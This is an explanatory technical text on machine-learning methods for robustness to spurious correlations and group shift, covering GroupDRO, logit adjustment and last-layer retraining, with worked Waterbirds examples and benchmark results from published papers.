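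The largest gaps in the table overstate the benefit of GroupDRO, because the regularisation made ERM worse. Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods with the penalty and stopping point chosen separately for each. GroupDRO then beat ERM in worst-group accuracy by 91.4% to 63.7% on Waterbirds, 88.9% to 47.8% on CelebA and 77.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The paper is known for these gains of roughly 10 to 40 points, though average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower.

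The gains were much smaller in Idrissi and colleagues' later comparison, mainly because its ERM baseline was much better.

### Adjusting for group size

Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds network with the strong L2 penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Minimising the highest training loss therefore doesn't quite minimise the highest test loss.

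Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term that shrinks with the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right].$$

The constant $C$ is chosen on validation data. On Waterbirds the best value was 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. GroupDRO therefore treats the two groups as equally bad when the training loss of waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because it would add a constant to the average loss.

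The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The worst-group gain on CelebA was only 1.1 points. With $C=4$, the correction was too strong on Waterbirds and lowered accuracy on the large groups.

### Small and mislabelled groups

An engineer who doesn't know which attribute matters might define groups by several. Four more yes-or-no attributes would split each of the four groups into 16. The 56 photographs of waterbirds on land would then average 3.5 per group. Loss estimates for such small groups are noisy, so GroupDRO, which trains on the group with the highest estimate, tends to pick groups whose estimates happen to be too high. If all the groups have the same true loss and equally noisy estimates, the highest of four estimates is on average about 1.0 standard deviation too high, and the highest of 64 about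 2.3.

GroupDRO's theoretical guarantees also weaken as the number of groups grows. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues' bound on the optimisation error is proportional to the number of groups and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so going from 4 groups to 64 would take at least 256 times as many steps for the same guarantee. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) finds that the smallest groups limit how well GroupDRO's guarantees carry over from training data to new data.

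Training GroupDRO with the wrong groups can do only moderate damage when the dataset is large. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA with 64 groups. To define them, they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. CelebA is large, though, with 162,770 training images, about 34 times as many as Waterbirds.

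Wrong group labels weaken GroupDRO's focus on the worst-off group. With the 10% labelling error described earlier, about two thirds of the photographs in the group "waterbirds on land" actually show birds on water, and the group's average loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.52. GroupDRO still gives this group the most weight because its loss is still the highest, but most of that weight goes to photographs the model already handles well.

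GroupDRO can still work with estimated groups. Kim and colleagues used their clustered groups to adapt TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts the label of a table row by weighting the labels of known rows. They updated only 0.016% of its parameters. In a simulation, two groups each made up 5% of the training data. When predicting labels for rows from these groups, TabPFN originally gave a median of 23% of the weight to known rows from the same group. GroupDRO raised this to 56% without using the true groups.

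### Groups with unpredictable labels

A group can have a high loss even when no model could do better on it. If a group's labels were coin flips, no model could have an expected log loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on it. Suppose the other three groups have losses of 0.2. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 0.1, the unpredictable group would have 98% of the weight after 100 steps. The objective would not change if the other groups' losses rose, as long as they stayed below 0.69. An engineer can check for this problem by logging each group's weight and loss. If a group keeps most of the weight but its loss does not fall, that loss may already be as low as it can get.

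Agarwal and Zhang (2022) give a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One group's outcome is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same prediction for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 on the first group and 0.29 on the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. GroupDRO selects 0.6 because its highest loss is lower. Compared with predicting 0.3, this lowers the loss on the noisy group by 0.03 but raises it on the predictable group by 0.21.

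Individual mislabelled examples can cause similar problems. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that outliers tend to dominate worst-case training, and mentions DORO, a method that discards a fraction of the highest-loss examples. Discarding them is risky when the rare examples are the hard ones. In Waterbirds, discarding the 5% of photographs with the highest loss could remove all 240 exceptions to the correlation.

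### Subtracting the best achievable loss

Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the highest excess loss, also called regret:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \right],$$

where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any model of the same type can achieve on group $g$. In their example this selects 0.3, with a highest excess of 0.03. As *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains, the change to the algorithm is simple. The engineer trains a separate ERM model on each group and subtracts its loss from the group's loss.

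Excess loss is not always the better criterion. Suppose the best achievable losses on two groups are 0 and 0.40. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. The highest excess loss is 0.50 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so minimising it selects the first. GroupDRO selects the second, which is far better on one group and almost as good on the other. Agarwal and Zhang give essentially this example and consider the second model arguably the right choice.

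A recent medical application is a good test because patients undergo different examinations, some more informative than others. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) group patients who had the same set of examinations. They estimate each group's best achievable loss by cross-validation, choosing a model on part of the group's data and measuring its loss on the rest. They subtract a margin for sampling error, because too high an estimate would hide part of the group's excess loss. During training, they multiply each group's weight by the exponential of its excess loss instead of its raw loss.

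In one simulation, the largest of four groups had 4,000 patients and nearly useless tests, with a best achievable loss of 1.01 (guessing gives 1.10). The smallest had 100 patients and informative tests, with a best achievable loss of 0.15. GroupDRO concentrated on the large group, whose loss could hardly fall, and left the small group's loss about 0.51 above its best achievable value. Basing the weights on this excess instead of the loss itself reduced the highest excess from 0.508 to 0.387. In another simulation, where the groups had no tests in common, the same change reduced it from 0.270 to 0.124. With six runs per method, the first difference could be due to chance, but the second is about three standard errors.

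The results on real data were mixed. The comparisons below use the same network and leave out the component of Konti and colleagues' full method that aligns the groups' features. On a US health survey, the highest excess was 0.275 with GroupDRO and 0.264 with excess loss. The groups had similar best achievable losses, so there was little to correct.

On heart-disease data from four hospitals, training on excess loss did worse than training on raw loss, scoring 0.276 against 0.197 (lower is better). The smallest hospital had only 123 patients, and the margin for error cut its estimated best loss from 0.238 to 0.076, which made the hospital seem much further from its optimum than it probably was. But the scores rely on the same unreliable estimates, and the highest raw loss in any hospital was lower with excess-loss training, 0.558 against 0.589. Excess loss is therefore worth trying when groups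 clearly differ in how predictable they are and each has enough data to measure this.

### Shifts outside every mixture

GroupDRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so it doesn't extend to a new hospital. GroupDRO can also fail when the groups stay the same but the examples within one of them change. If most of the 56 waterbirds on land stood in front of bamboo, a low loss on them would be weak evidence of a low loss on waterbirds in a broadleaf forest.

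*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends the objective to such changes. The new objective is the worst loss over all mixtures of groups and over small shifts within each group. A shift may move an example's features by up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ without changing its label, so smaller groups get more protection. In Waterbirds, the limit is 7.9 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

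Moving the features matters because reweighting the 56 photographs cannot represent a background that none of them contains. Jo and colleagues changed the data split so that the training and test sets had different rare groups. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed in these tests while theirs did well. But the extension covers only examples whose features are close to those of training examples, so it may not cover scans from a very different hospital.

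### GroupDRO in language-model training

Language models learn from many sources of data, which can serve as groups. DoReMi, a 2023 method, runs GroupDRO on a small model to decide how much of each source to use when pretraining a large one. In 2026 researchers also applied the idea to post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, match human preferences or solve problems.

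Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, grouped mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them, so the groups changed as the model improved. Their baseline was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. The baseline weighted all problems equally, while the GroupDRO version gave more weight to groups with a high recent loss.

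Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3 models and measured how often at least one of eight answers was correct. GroupDRO raised this rate from 50.7% to 55.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the 4-billion model and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the 8-billion model. These are gains of 5 to 7 percentage points; the paper's headline figures of 9% to 13% are relative. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

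The reason the method works is less clear. GRPO standardises the scores of a problem's answers so that they average zero, whether the problem is easy or hard. The loss that sets the weights therefore depends largely on how far the model has moved from earlier versions of itself, and may be a poor measure of difficulty. Panaganti and colleagues also tried weighting all problems equally and generating more answers for some groups than for others, while keeping the average number the same. The gains were about as large, at 5.4 to 6.0 points.

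Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, studied how to track the worst source while it keeps changing. In their experiments on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the worst source changed an average of 41 times per 1,000 steps. Measuring every source at every step would be expensive, so their sampler observes only the sources it uses. In its basic form it selects the source with the highest value of

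$$\hat{\mu}_k + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N_k}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is a running average of the loss on source $k$, $N_k$ counts the samples from it with less weight on older ones, and $c$ is a constant. If the sampler ignores a source for a while, $N_k$ shrinks and the second term grows until the source gets another turn.

The table compares this sampler with uniform sampling. The last column gives the change in average accuracy across sources, in percentage points. Preference training teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer.

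| Training and model | Worst source, uniform | Worst source, adaptive | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | −1.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | −0.7 |
| Preference training, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | +1.1 |
| Preference training, Llama3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | +0.8 |
| GRPO on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
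| GRPO on common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | +3.7 |

Accuracy on the worst source rose in all six settings, by 1.4 to 7.0 points, with almost no extra training time. Some of these gains were measured on few test questions. The common-sense scores are all consistent with a worst category of 86 questions, in which case the 7-point gain would be six more correct answers. Zang and colleagues ran three seeds for preference training with Qwen2.5-3B and found a gain of 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0.

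Despite its name, their method compares raw losses. Its "regret" is the gap between the current worst loss and the best achievable worst loss, summed over training, so the method could still train too much on a source with unpredictable answers. In the preference experiments they also tested AutoMixAlign, which uses excess loss and trains a specialist model on each source to estimate it. The better of its two versions reached 80.3% on the worst source with Qwen2.5-3B and 77.4% with Llama3.2-3B, compared with 79.3% and 77.4% for the raw-loss sampler. With these three sources, excess loss brought little benefit and required training three additional models.

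## Logit adjustment: correcting for class and group frequencies

Logit adjustment shifts a classifier's raw scores, called logits, by the logarithm of each class's or group's frequency in the training data. An engineer can apply the shift to a trained network or build it into the loss. Reweighting and GroupDRO instead change how much each example counts during training.

### The correction from Bayes' rule

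Let $\pi_y$ be the share of class $y$ in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $y$ for an input $x$ from the training distribution is

$$P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{P_{\text{tr}}(x)}.$$

Suppose the shift is a pure label shift, so $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same, and all classes are equally common at test time. Replacing $\pi_y$ with a constant gives

$$P_{\text{bal}}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_y}.$$

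A network's logits $f_y(x)$ estimate $\log P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid x)$, up to a constant that is the same for every class. The best prediction for balanced classes is therefore the class with the highest value of $f_y(x) - \log \pi_y$. If the estimates are accurate, no other classifier has a lower balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates.

If the future shares are known but unequal, the engineer also adds their logarithms. Suppose the model from the specialist clinic described earlier gives a patient a 90% probability of having the disease, or odds of 9 to 1. At the general practice, where 1% of patients have the disease instead of 50%, the odds are 99 times lower, and the probability is about 8%.

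### Class frequency and group frequency in Waterbirds

When an attribute is spuriously correlated with the class, the frequency to correct for is that of the class given the attribute, $P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid a)$. Suppose a network gives a photograph taken on land a 95% probability of showing a landbird, which is a log-odds of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,682 to 1,113 overall, so correcting for class frequency subtracts $\log(3{,}682/1{,}113) = 1.20$. On land backgrounds the counts are 3,498 to 56, so correcting for class frequency given the background subtracts 4.13.

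The table shows the resulting probability of a landbird for this photograph and for one with a water background, for which the network's probability of a waterbird is 95%.

| Correction | Photograph on land | Photograph on water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| Class frequency | 85% | 2% |
| Frequency given the background | 23% | 23% |

Correcting for the background changes the prediction for the photograph on land from landbird to waterbird. This is reasonable because the background alone would justify a 98.4% probability of a landbird, so a score of only 95% means that the bird itself looks more like a waterbird.

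Correcting for class frequency shifts the predictions for both photographs towards "waterbird", so it helps with waterbirds on land but hurts with landbirds on water, the second-smallest group.

### Adjusting after training or in the loss

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, set out two ways to use this correction. After ordinary training, the engineer can predict the class with the highest value of

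$$f_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y,$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. Alternatively, the engineer can train with the loss

$$\ell(y, f(x)) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(f_y(x) + \tau\log\pi_y\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(f_k(x) + \tau\log\pi_k\right)}$$

and use the plain logits $f_y(x)$ at test time. The sign is positive here because the offset accounts for the class frequencies during training, which leaves the network to learn the rest. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, derived the same loss with $\tau = 1$ and called it balanced softmax.

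To correct for the background, the engineer replaces $\pi_y$ with $P_{\text{tr}}(y \mid a)$. The after-training form then requires a person or a second classifier to label the background of every new photograph. The loss form requires background labels only for the training photographs. If those are missing, *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) proposes estimating the group frequencies from the outputs of an ERM model.

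Setting $\tau = 1$ is right if the network is calibrated, meaning that when it gives photographs a 95% probability of showing a landbird, 95% of them do. Many networks are overconfident. If a network doubles all its log-odds, the log-odds for the photograph on land are 5.89 instead of 2.94, and subtracting 4.13 leaves an 85% probability of a landbird. Setting $\tau = 2$ doubles the correction too, which restores the right prediction. Menon and colleagues suggest choosing $\tau$ by measuring calibration on held-out data.

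For a convex problem, adding the offset to the logits in the training loss is equivalent to subtracting it after ordinary training. If $g_y = f_y + \tau\log\pi_y$, the adjusted loss for $f$ is the ordinary loss for $g$, so using $f$ at test time is the same as training $g$ normally and then subtracting the offset. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the offset can lead training to a different solution with different features.

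The forms also differ in practice once a network fits all its training data. Its logits keep growing, so an offset of fixed size has less and less effect. If the offset is applied after training, the engineer can compensate by raising $\tau$, which takes almost no computation, but changing $\tau$ in the loss requires retraining.

### Additive and multiplicative margins

The adjusted loss requires a larger margin for rare classes. With background frequencies and $\tau = 1$, the loss on a waterbird on land is

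$$\log\left(1 + e^{4.13}\,e^{-m}\right),$$

where the margin $m$ is the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. The network has to reach a margin of 4.13 to get the loss down to $\log 2$, which an ordinary loss would give for a tie. For a landbird on land, the loss is $\log 2$ even when the correct logit is 4.13 too low.

*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) explains the effect through gradients. If two examples have the same logit, the one from the rarer class has the larger gradient. When the two class logits are equal, the gradient is 0.98 for a waterbird on land and 0.02 for a landbird on land. Under the ordinary loss, it is 0.5 for both.

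Menon and colleagues show that reweighting and logit adjustment belong to one family of losses. Each loss in the family is defined by a positive number $\delta_y$ for each class $y$. It weights class $y$ by $\delta_y/\pi_y$ and adds a margin of $\log(\delta_k/\delta_y)$ over each other class $k$. Setting every $\delta_y$ to 1 gives reweighting, and setting $\delta_y = \pi_y$ gives logit adjustment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising any loss in the family also minimises the balanced error, so the choice between them matters only when the data or the model is limited.

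Additive offsets have the same weakness as weights. When $m$ is large, $\log(1 + e^{\iota}e^{-m})$ is approximately $e^{\iota}e^{-m}$, so the offset $\iota$ acts like a weight of $e^{\iota}$. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove that for linear classifiers on separable data, neither weights nor additive offsets affect the boundary in the limit. Multiplying the margin does affect it. Their vector-scaling loss includes all three adjustments:

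$$\ell = \omega_y \log\left(1 + e^{\iota_y}\,e^{-\Delta_y m}\right).$$

Here $\omega_y$ is the weight, $\iota_y$ the additive offset and $\Delta_y$ the multiplicative factor. With a smaller $\Delta_y$, class $y$ needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. In the earlier example, the common class is at $x=-1$ and the rare class is at $x=+1$. If $\Delta$ is 1 for the common class and 0.5 for the rare one, the boundary converges to $x=-1/3$ as the parameters grow, twice as far from the rare class as from the common one. With weights or additive offsets, it would move back to 0.

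The multiplicative factor reduces the rare class's influence early in training, because when all logits are zero it has the same effect on the gradient as a weight of $\Delta_y$. Additive offsets counteract this and speed up training. On an unbalanced set of images, Kini and colleagues found that adding them raised training accuracy after 200 epochs from about 93% to 97%. After 300 epochs, balanced test accuracy was similar with and without them.

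They also tested group versions of these losses on Waterbirds, training for 300 epochs without early stopping. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with ERM, 70.1% with additive offsets, 75.4% with multiplicative factors and 76.7% with both, compared with 75.2% for GroupDRO under the same conditions. Over ten runs, the gain over ERM is about two standard errors with additive offsets and more than eight with both.

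This ranking fits the theory, but the test may have put additive offsets at a disadvantage. The paper's printed formula gives the smallest groups the lowest $\iota$, which would shrink their margins in this loss instead of enlarging them. The formula could be a misprint.

### Results on long-tailed data

Most of the evidence for logit adjustment comes from long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. Researchers usually make them by removing images from a balanced dataset, and they test models on an equal number of images from each class. In the versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 below, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes with between 5 and 1,280 images each, and iNaturalist has photographs of 8,142 species.

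The table shows the average class accuracy that Menon and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | ERM | After training, $\tau=1$ | After training, best $\tau$ | In the loss, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 72.8% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 38.4% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet-LT | 46.9% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| iNaturalist | 61.3% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.4% |

With $\tau = 1$, the loss form beat ERM by 4 to 6 points and beat the after-training form by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Tuning $\tau$ made a large difference only on CIFAR-10-LT. The "best $\tau$" column shows results with the best possible $\tau$, so it is closer to an upper bound than to what an engineer could expect.

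Dividing the logits is less reliable than shifting them. A popular method, weight normalisation, divides each class's logit by the size of that class's weights in the final layer, because rare classes often have smaller weights. At standard strength it lowered accuracy on iNaturalist to about 52%, although a tuned version reached 65.9%. Menon and colleagues point out that division can't make a negative logit positive, so a rare class with a negative logit can never overtake a class with a positive one. They also found that the link between class frequency and weight size disappeared or reversed when they trained with the Adam optimiser.

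A loss with a theoretical guarantee does not always give the highest accuracy. On iNaturalist, Menon and colleagues raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.4% by adding a further margin that depends only on the true class, although this addition has no guarantee for the balanced error. The same addition lowered accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 51.1% to 48.8%.

The advantage of multiplicative factors also mostly disappeared in ordinary training. On CIFAR-100-LT, Kini and colleagues measured an accuracy of 38.8% for ERM, 42.9% for additive offsets, 42.6% for multiplicative factors and 43.5% for both together. They tuned the settings on the test images, which favours the combined loss because it has more settings to tune.

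### The frequencies a model has absorbed

The derivation assumes that a network has learned the class frequencies in its training data exactly. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, found that this is often not the case. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, their network favoured the common classes more strongly than the counts implied. They therefore replace $\pi_y$ with the network's average predicted probability over the training set:

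$$\hat{\pi}_y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x_i).$$

If a Waterbirds network predicted landbirds with an average probability of 80%, when their true frequency is 76.8%, the class correction would be $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ instead of 1.20.

On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy was 47.6% with ERM, 52.9% after a correction based on class counts and 53.4% after one based on the model's average predictions. Across six combinations of dataset and imbalance, using average predictions instead of counts improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, with the largest gains where the imbalance was greatest. The training procedure mattered more. Bhat and colleagues' ERM baseline was 9 points more accurate than Menon and colleagues' on the same benchmark with the same type of network, which put it above even Menon and colleagues' adjusted models.

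If a network fits every training example with near certainty, its average predictions on the training set closely match the class frequencies, so the estimate doesn't reflect the network's bias on new images. Held-out data with the same class mixture as the training set would give a more informative estimate.

Knowing the class frequencies in the test set can matter more than refining the estimate of those in the training set. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes LADE, a method that adjusts the logits to the test set's class frequencies. Bhat and colleagues compared it with balanced softmax, which always assumes equal classes, on versions of ImageNet-LT with different test frequencies. With equal classes, balanced softmax reached 52.3% and LADE 53.0%. When the classes rare in training were up to 50 times as common as the others in the test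 set, balanced softmax reached 39.7% and LADE 50.0%. Bhat and colleagues' own method reached 51.1% in that test.

### Correcting the same imbalance twice

Balanced sampling already changes the class frequencies a network learns from. If an engineer draws the four Waterbirds groups equally often, a well-trained network should give the photograph on land a 23% probability of showing a landbird. Subtracting 4.13 as well would reduce this to 0.5%. The offset should therefore use the sampler's frequencies, which are equal here and need no correction.

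Ren and colleagues analysed the effect of using balanced sampling and balanced softmax together as the training loss approaches zero. The combination weights a class of size $n$ by about $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. With an imbalance of 100 to 1, the rarest class gets 10,000 times the weight of the most common one.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-100-LT in their 2023 study of resampling. All three of their models also used an augmentation that pastes backgrounds from common classes onto other images. Common classes here have more than 100 training images, and rare ones have fewer than 20.

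| Method | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

When balanced sampling was added to logit adjustment, the common classes lost 13.7 points and the rare ones gained 5.3. This is an overcorrection if all classes matter equally, but someone who cares mainly about the rare classes might accept it.

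Applying logit adjustment both in the loss and after training causes the same problem. On ImageNet-LT, Bhat and colleagues found that a count-based correction lowered the accuracy of models already trained with the adjusted loss. Correcting instead for the remaining bias, estimated from the models' predictions, raised a fully fine-tuned network's accuracy from 53.8% to 54.7%.

### Why it suits small groups

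Logit adjustment keeps all 4,795 Waterbirds photographs, whereas undersampling keeps 224. The offset of 4.13 is also easy to estimate, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1/56 + 1/3{,}498} \approx 0.13$. Even with five waterbirds on land, the standard error would be about 0.45. Learning what these birds look like from five photographs would be much harder, but the network can also learn from the 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water.

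Jiang and Teney recommend logit adjustment for small datasets with large shifts, based on the rules their algorithm selector learned. This agrees with *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which suggests that logit adjustment should work better than undersampling when minority groups contain few distinct examples.

### Where logit adjustment fails

Tuning $\tau$ can correct a network that exaggerates all its log-odds by the same factor, but not one that is overconfident about some photographs and underconfident about others. A network that has memorised its training set may give a 99.99% probability of "landbird" to both a clear landbird and a badly misjudged waterbird, and no offset can separate the two.

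Shifting the logits also can't add information that the features lack. Suppose a network has learned to recognise only backgrounds, and it gives every photograph with a land background a 98.4% probability of showing a landbird. Subtracting 4.13 from the log-odds lowers that probability to 50%. This removes the influence of the background, but the features contain no information about the bird, so the predictions are no better than chance.

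Bhat and colleagues' results suggest that features limit the correction in practice. On a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance of 200 to 1, retraining only the final classifier with the adjusted loss gave 77.2% accuracy, while retraining the whole network gave 80.8%.

Changing the features can also reduce accuracy, as Shi, Wei and colleagues found in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2024). They trained CLIP on long-tailed data with the adjusted loss. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet-LT and 46.4% on Places-LT, a dataset of scenes. Training only the classifier gave 73.5% and 48.5%. Full fine-tuning improved accuracy on common classes but reduced it on rare ones.

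Their explanation is that full fine-tuning fits the few rare training images so closely that new images of the same classes have noticeably different features. This breaks the assumption that $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. The correct offset would then include an extra term,

$$\log\pi_y + \log\frac{P_{\text{tr}}(x \mid y)}{P_{\text{te}}(x \mid y)},$$

which varies from image to image and which nobody can estimate reliably from a handful of examples. If the training distribution makes an image of a rare class look ten times less likely than it really is, the log-odds for that class are too low by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. Fine-tuning only a small part of the network, between about 0.1% and 2% of the parameters, kept the features of training and test images more alike and gave better results.

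The correction also covers only labelled attributes. Nguyen and colleagues found that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in the images.

Logit adjustment can't correct for an unseen domain, because the training data contain no frequencies for it. If the Waterbirds training set contained no waterbirds on land, the offset would be infinite and the adjusted classifier would label every bird photographed on land a waterbird. Adding a small number to each count would make the offset finite, but the size of the offset would depend on the number chosen.

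## Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining can change the weight of every feature, whereas logit adjustment only adds an offset to each class's score. Neither method can add information that the features lack.

### DFR and CRT

A network's last layer is a linear classifier that turns the backbone's features into logits. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose deep feature reweighting (DFR), which has four steps:

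1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the final layer.
3. Collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group, preferably examples that the network has not trained on.
4. Compute the features of these examples and fit a new linear classifier to them by logistic regression.

The balanced set is small compared with the number of features, so Kirichenko and colleagues add an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero. They fit the classifier ten times on different random balanced subsets and average the weights. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune.

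Classifier retraining (CRT), a 2019 method for long-tailed data, also refits the final layer, but it uses the original training data and samples each class equally often. It needs only class labels, whereas DFR needs group labels for the balanced set and, in its recommended form, held-out data.

On Waterbirds, CRT, like class undersampling, leaves the correlation between bird and background in place, so using the background still helps the new classifier fit its training data. In a test without attribute labels, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% for ERM, 76.3% for CRT and 89.0% for DFR. DFR could also balance only the classes in this test, so its advantage probably came from the held-out photographs, in which each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

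### What refitting changes

A simplified version of Waterbirds shows how much the last layer can matter. Let $y$ be $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, and let $a$ be $+1$ for water backgrounds and $-1$ for land. The classes are equally common, and $a = y$ in 95% of the training data. The backbone outputs two features: the background $a$ itself, and a bird feature $z$ that is normally distributed with mean $1.5y$ and standard deviation 1. The best classifier for the training mixture and the best one for balanced groups then have these log-odds for "waterbird":

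$$\text{training mixture: } 3z + 2.94a \qquad\qquad \text{balanced groups: } 3z$$

The first classifier labels a waterbird on land correctly only if $z$ exceeds 0.98, which happens 70% of the time. On the usual background its accuracy is 99.3%, so its average on the training mixture is 97.9%. The second classifier is right 93.3% of the time in every group. The two classifiers use the same features and differ only in the weight on the background.

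In this example, refitting has the same effect as logit adjustment for the frequency of each class given the background. But new photographs don't need background labels, because the features already encode the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues report results close to these numbers on the real Waterbirds dataset. The table also includes published GroupDRO results, and the averages are again for the training mixture.

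| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matched GroupDRO on three of the four datasets while using group labels only for the validation data. GroupDRO also used them for the training data. However, DFR fits its classifier to the validation examples, while GroupDRO uses them only for tuning. In Waterbirds, half of the validation waterbirds are on land, so DFR gets more than twice as many examples of this group, the rarest, as the training set contains. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone with such labels should use them to find a better model, not just to tune settings.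 That is good advice, but the comparison would be fairer if GroupDRO could train on the same examples.

### Whether ERM already learns the right features

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude more broadly that ERM learns the features that matter even when it relies on the wrong ones, and that the problem is in the weights of the last layer. They tested this by training ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with plain grey.

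| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary test photographs | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised birds about equally well without the misleading background. A network trained only on grey backgrounds did only slightly better, at 95.5%.

The last row also suggests an alternative explanation, that much of what this network learned about birds may have come from pretraining on ImageNet. Its later training data had no birds on the wrong background, so the network could have fitted that data using the background alone.

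Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training examples. The bottom image always matched the label but was harder to classify. Depending on the version of the dataset, it showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. When the top image matched the label in every training example, the networks relied on it entirely and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to their features on balanced data could still classify the bottom image well if it showed a digit or clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the top image matched the label in 95% or 99% of examples, refitting came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions.

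In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether specialised training produces better features than ERM. They trained networks with ERM, reweighting and GroupDRO, then refitted the last layer of each on the same kind of balanced held-out data. If GroupDRO had produced better features for classifying birds, its advantage over ERM should have remained after the refit.

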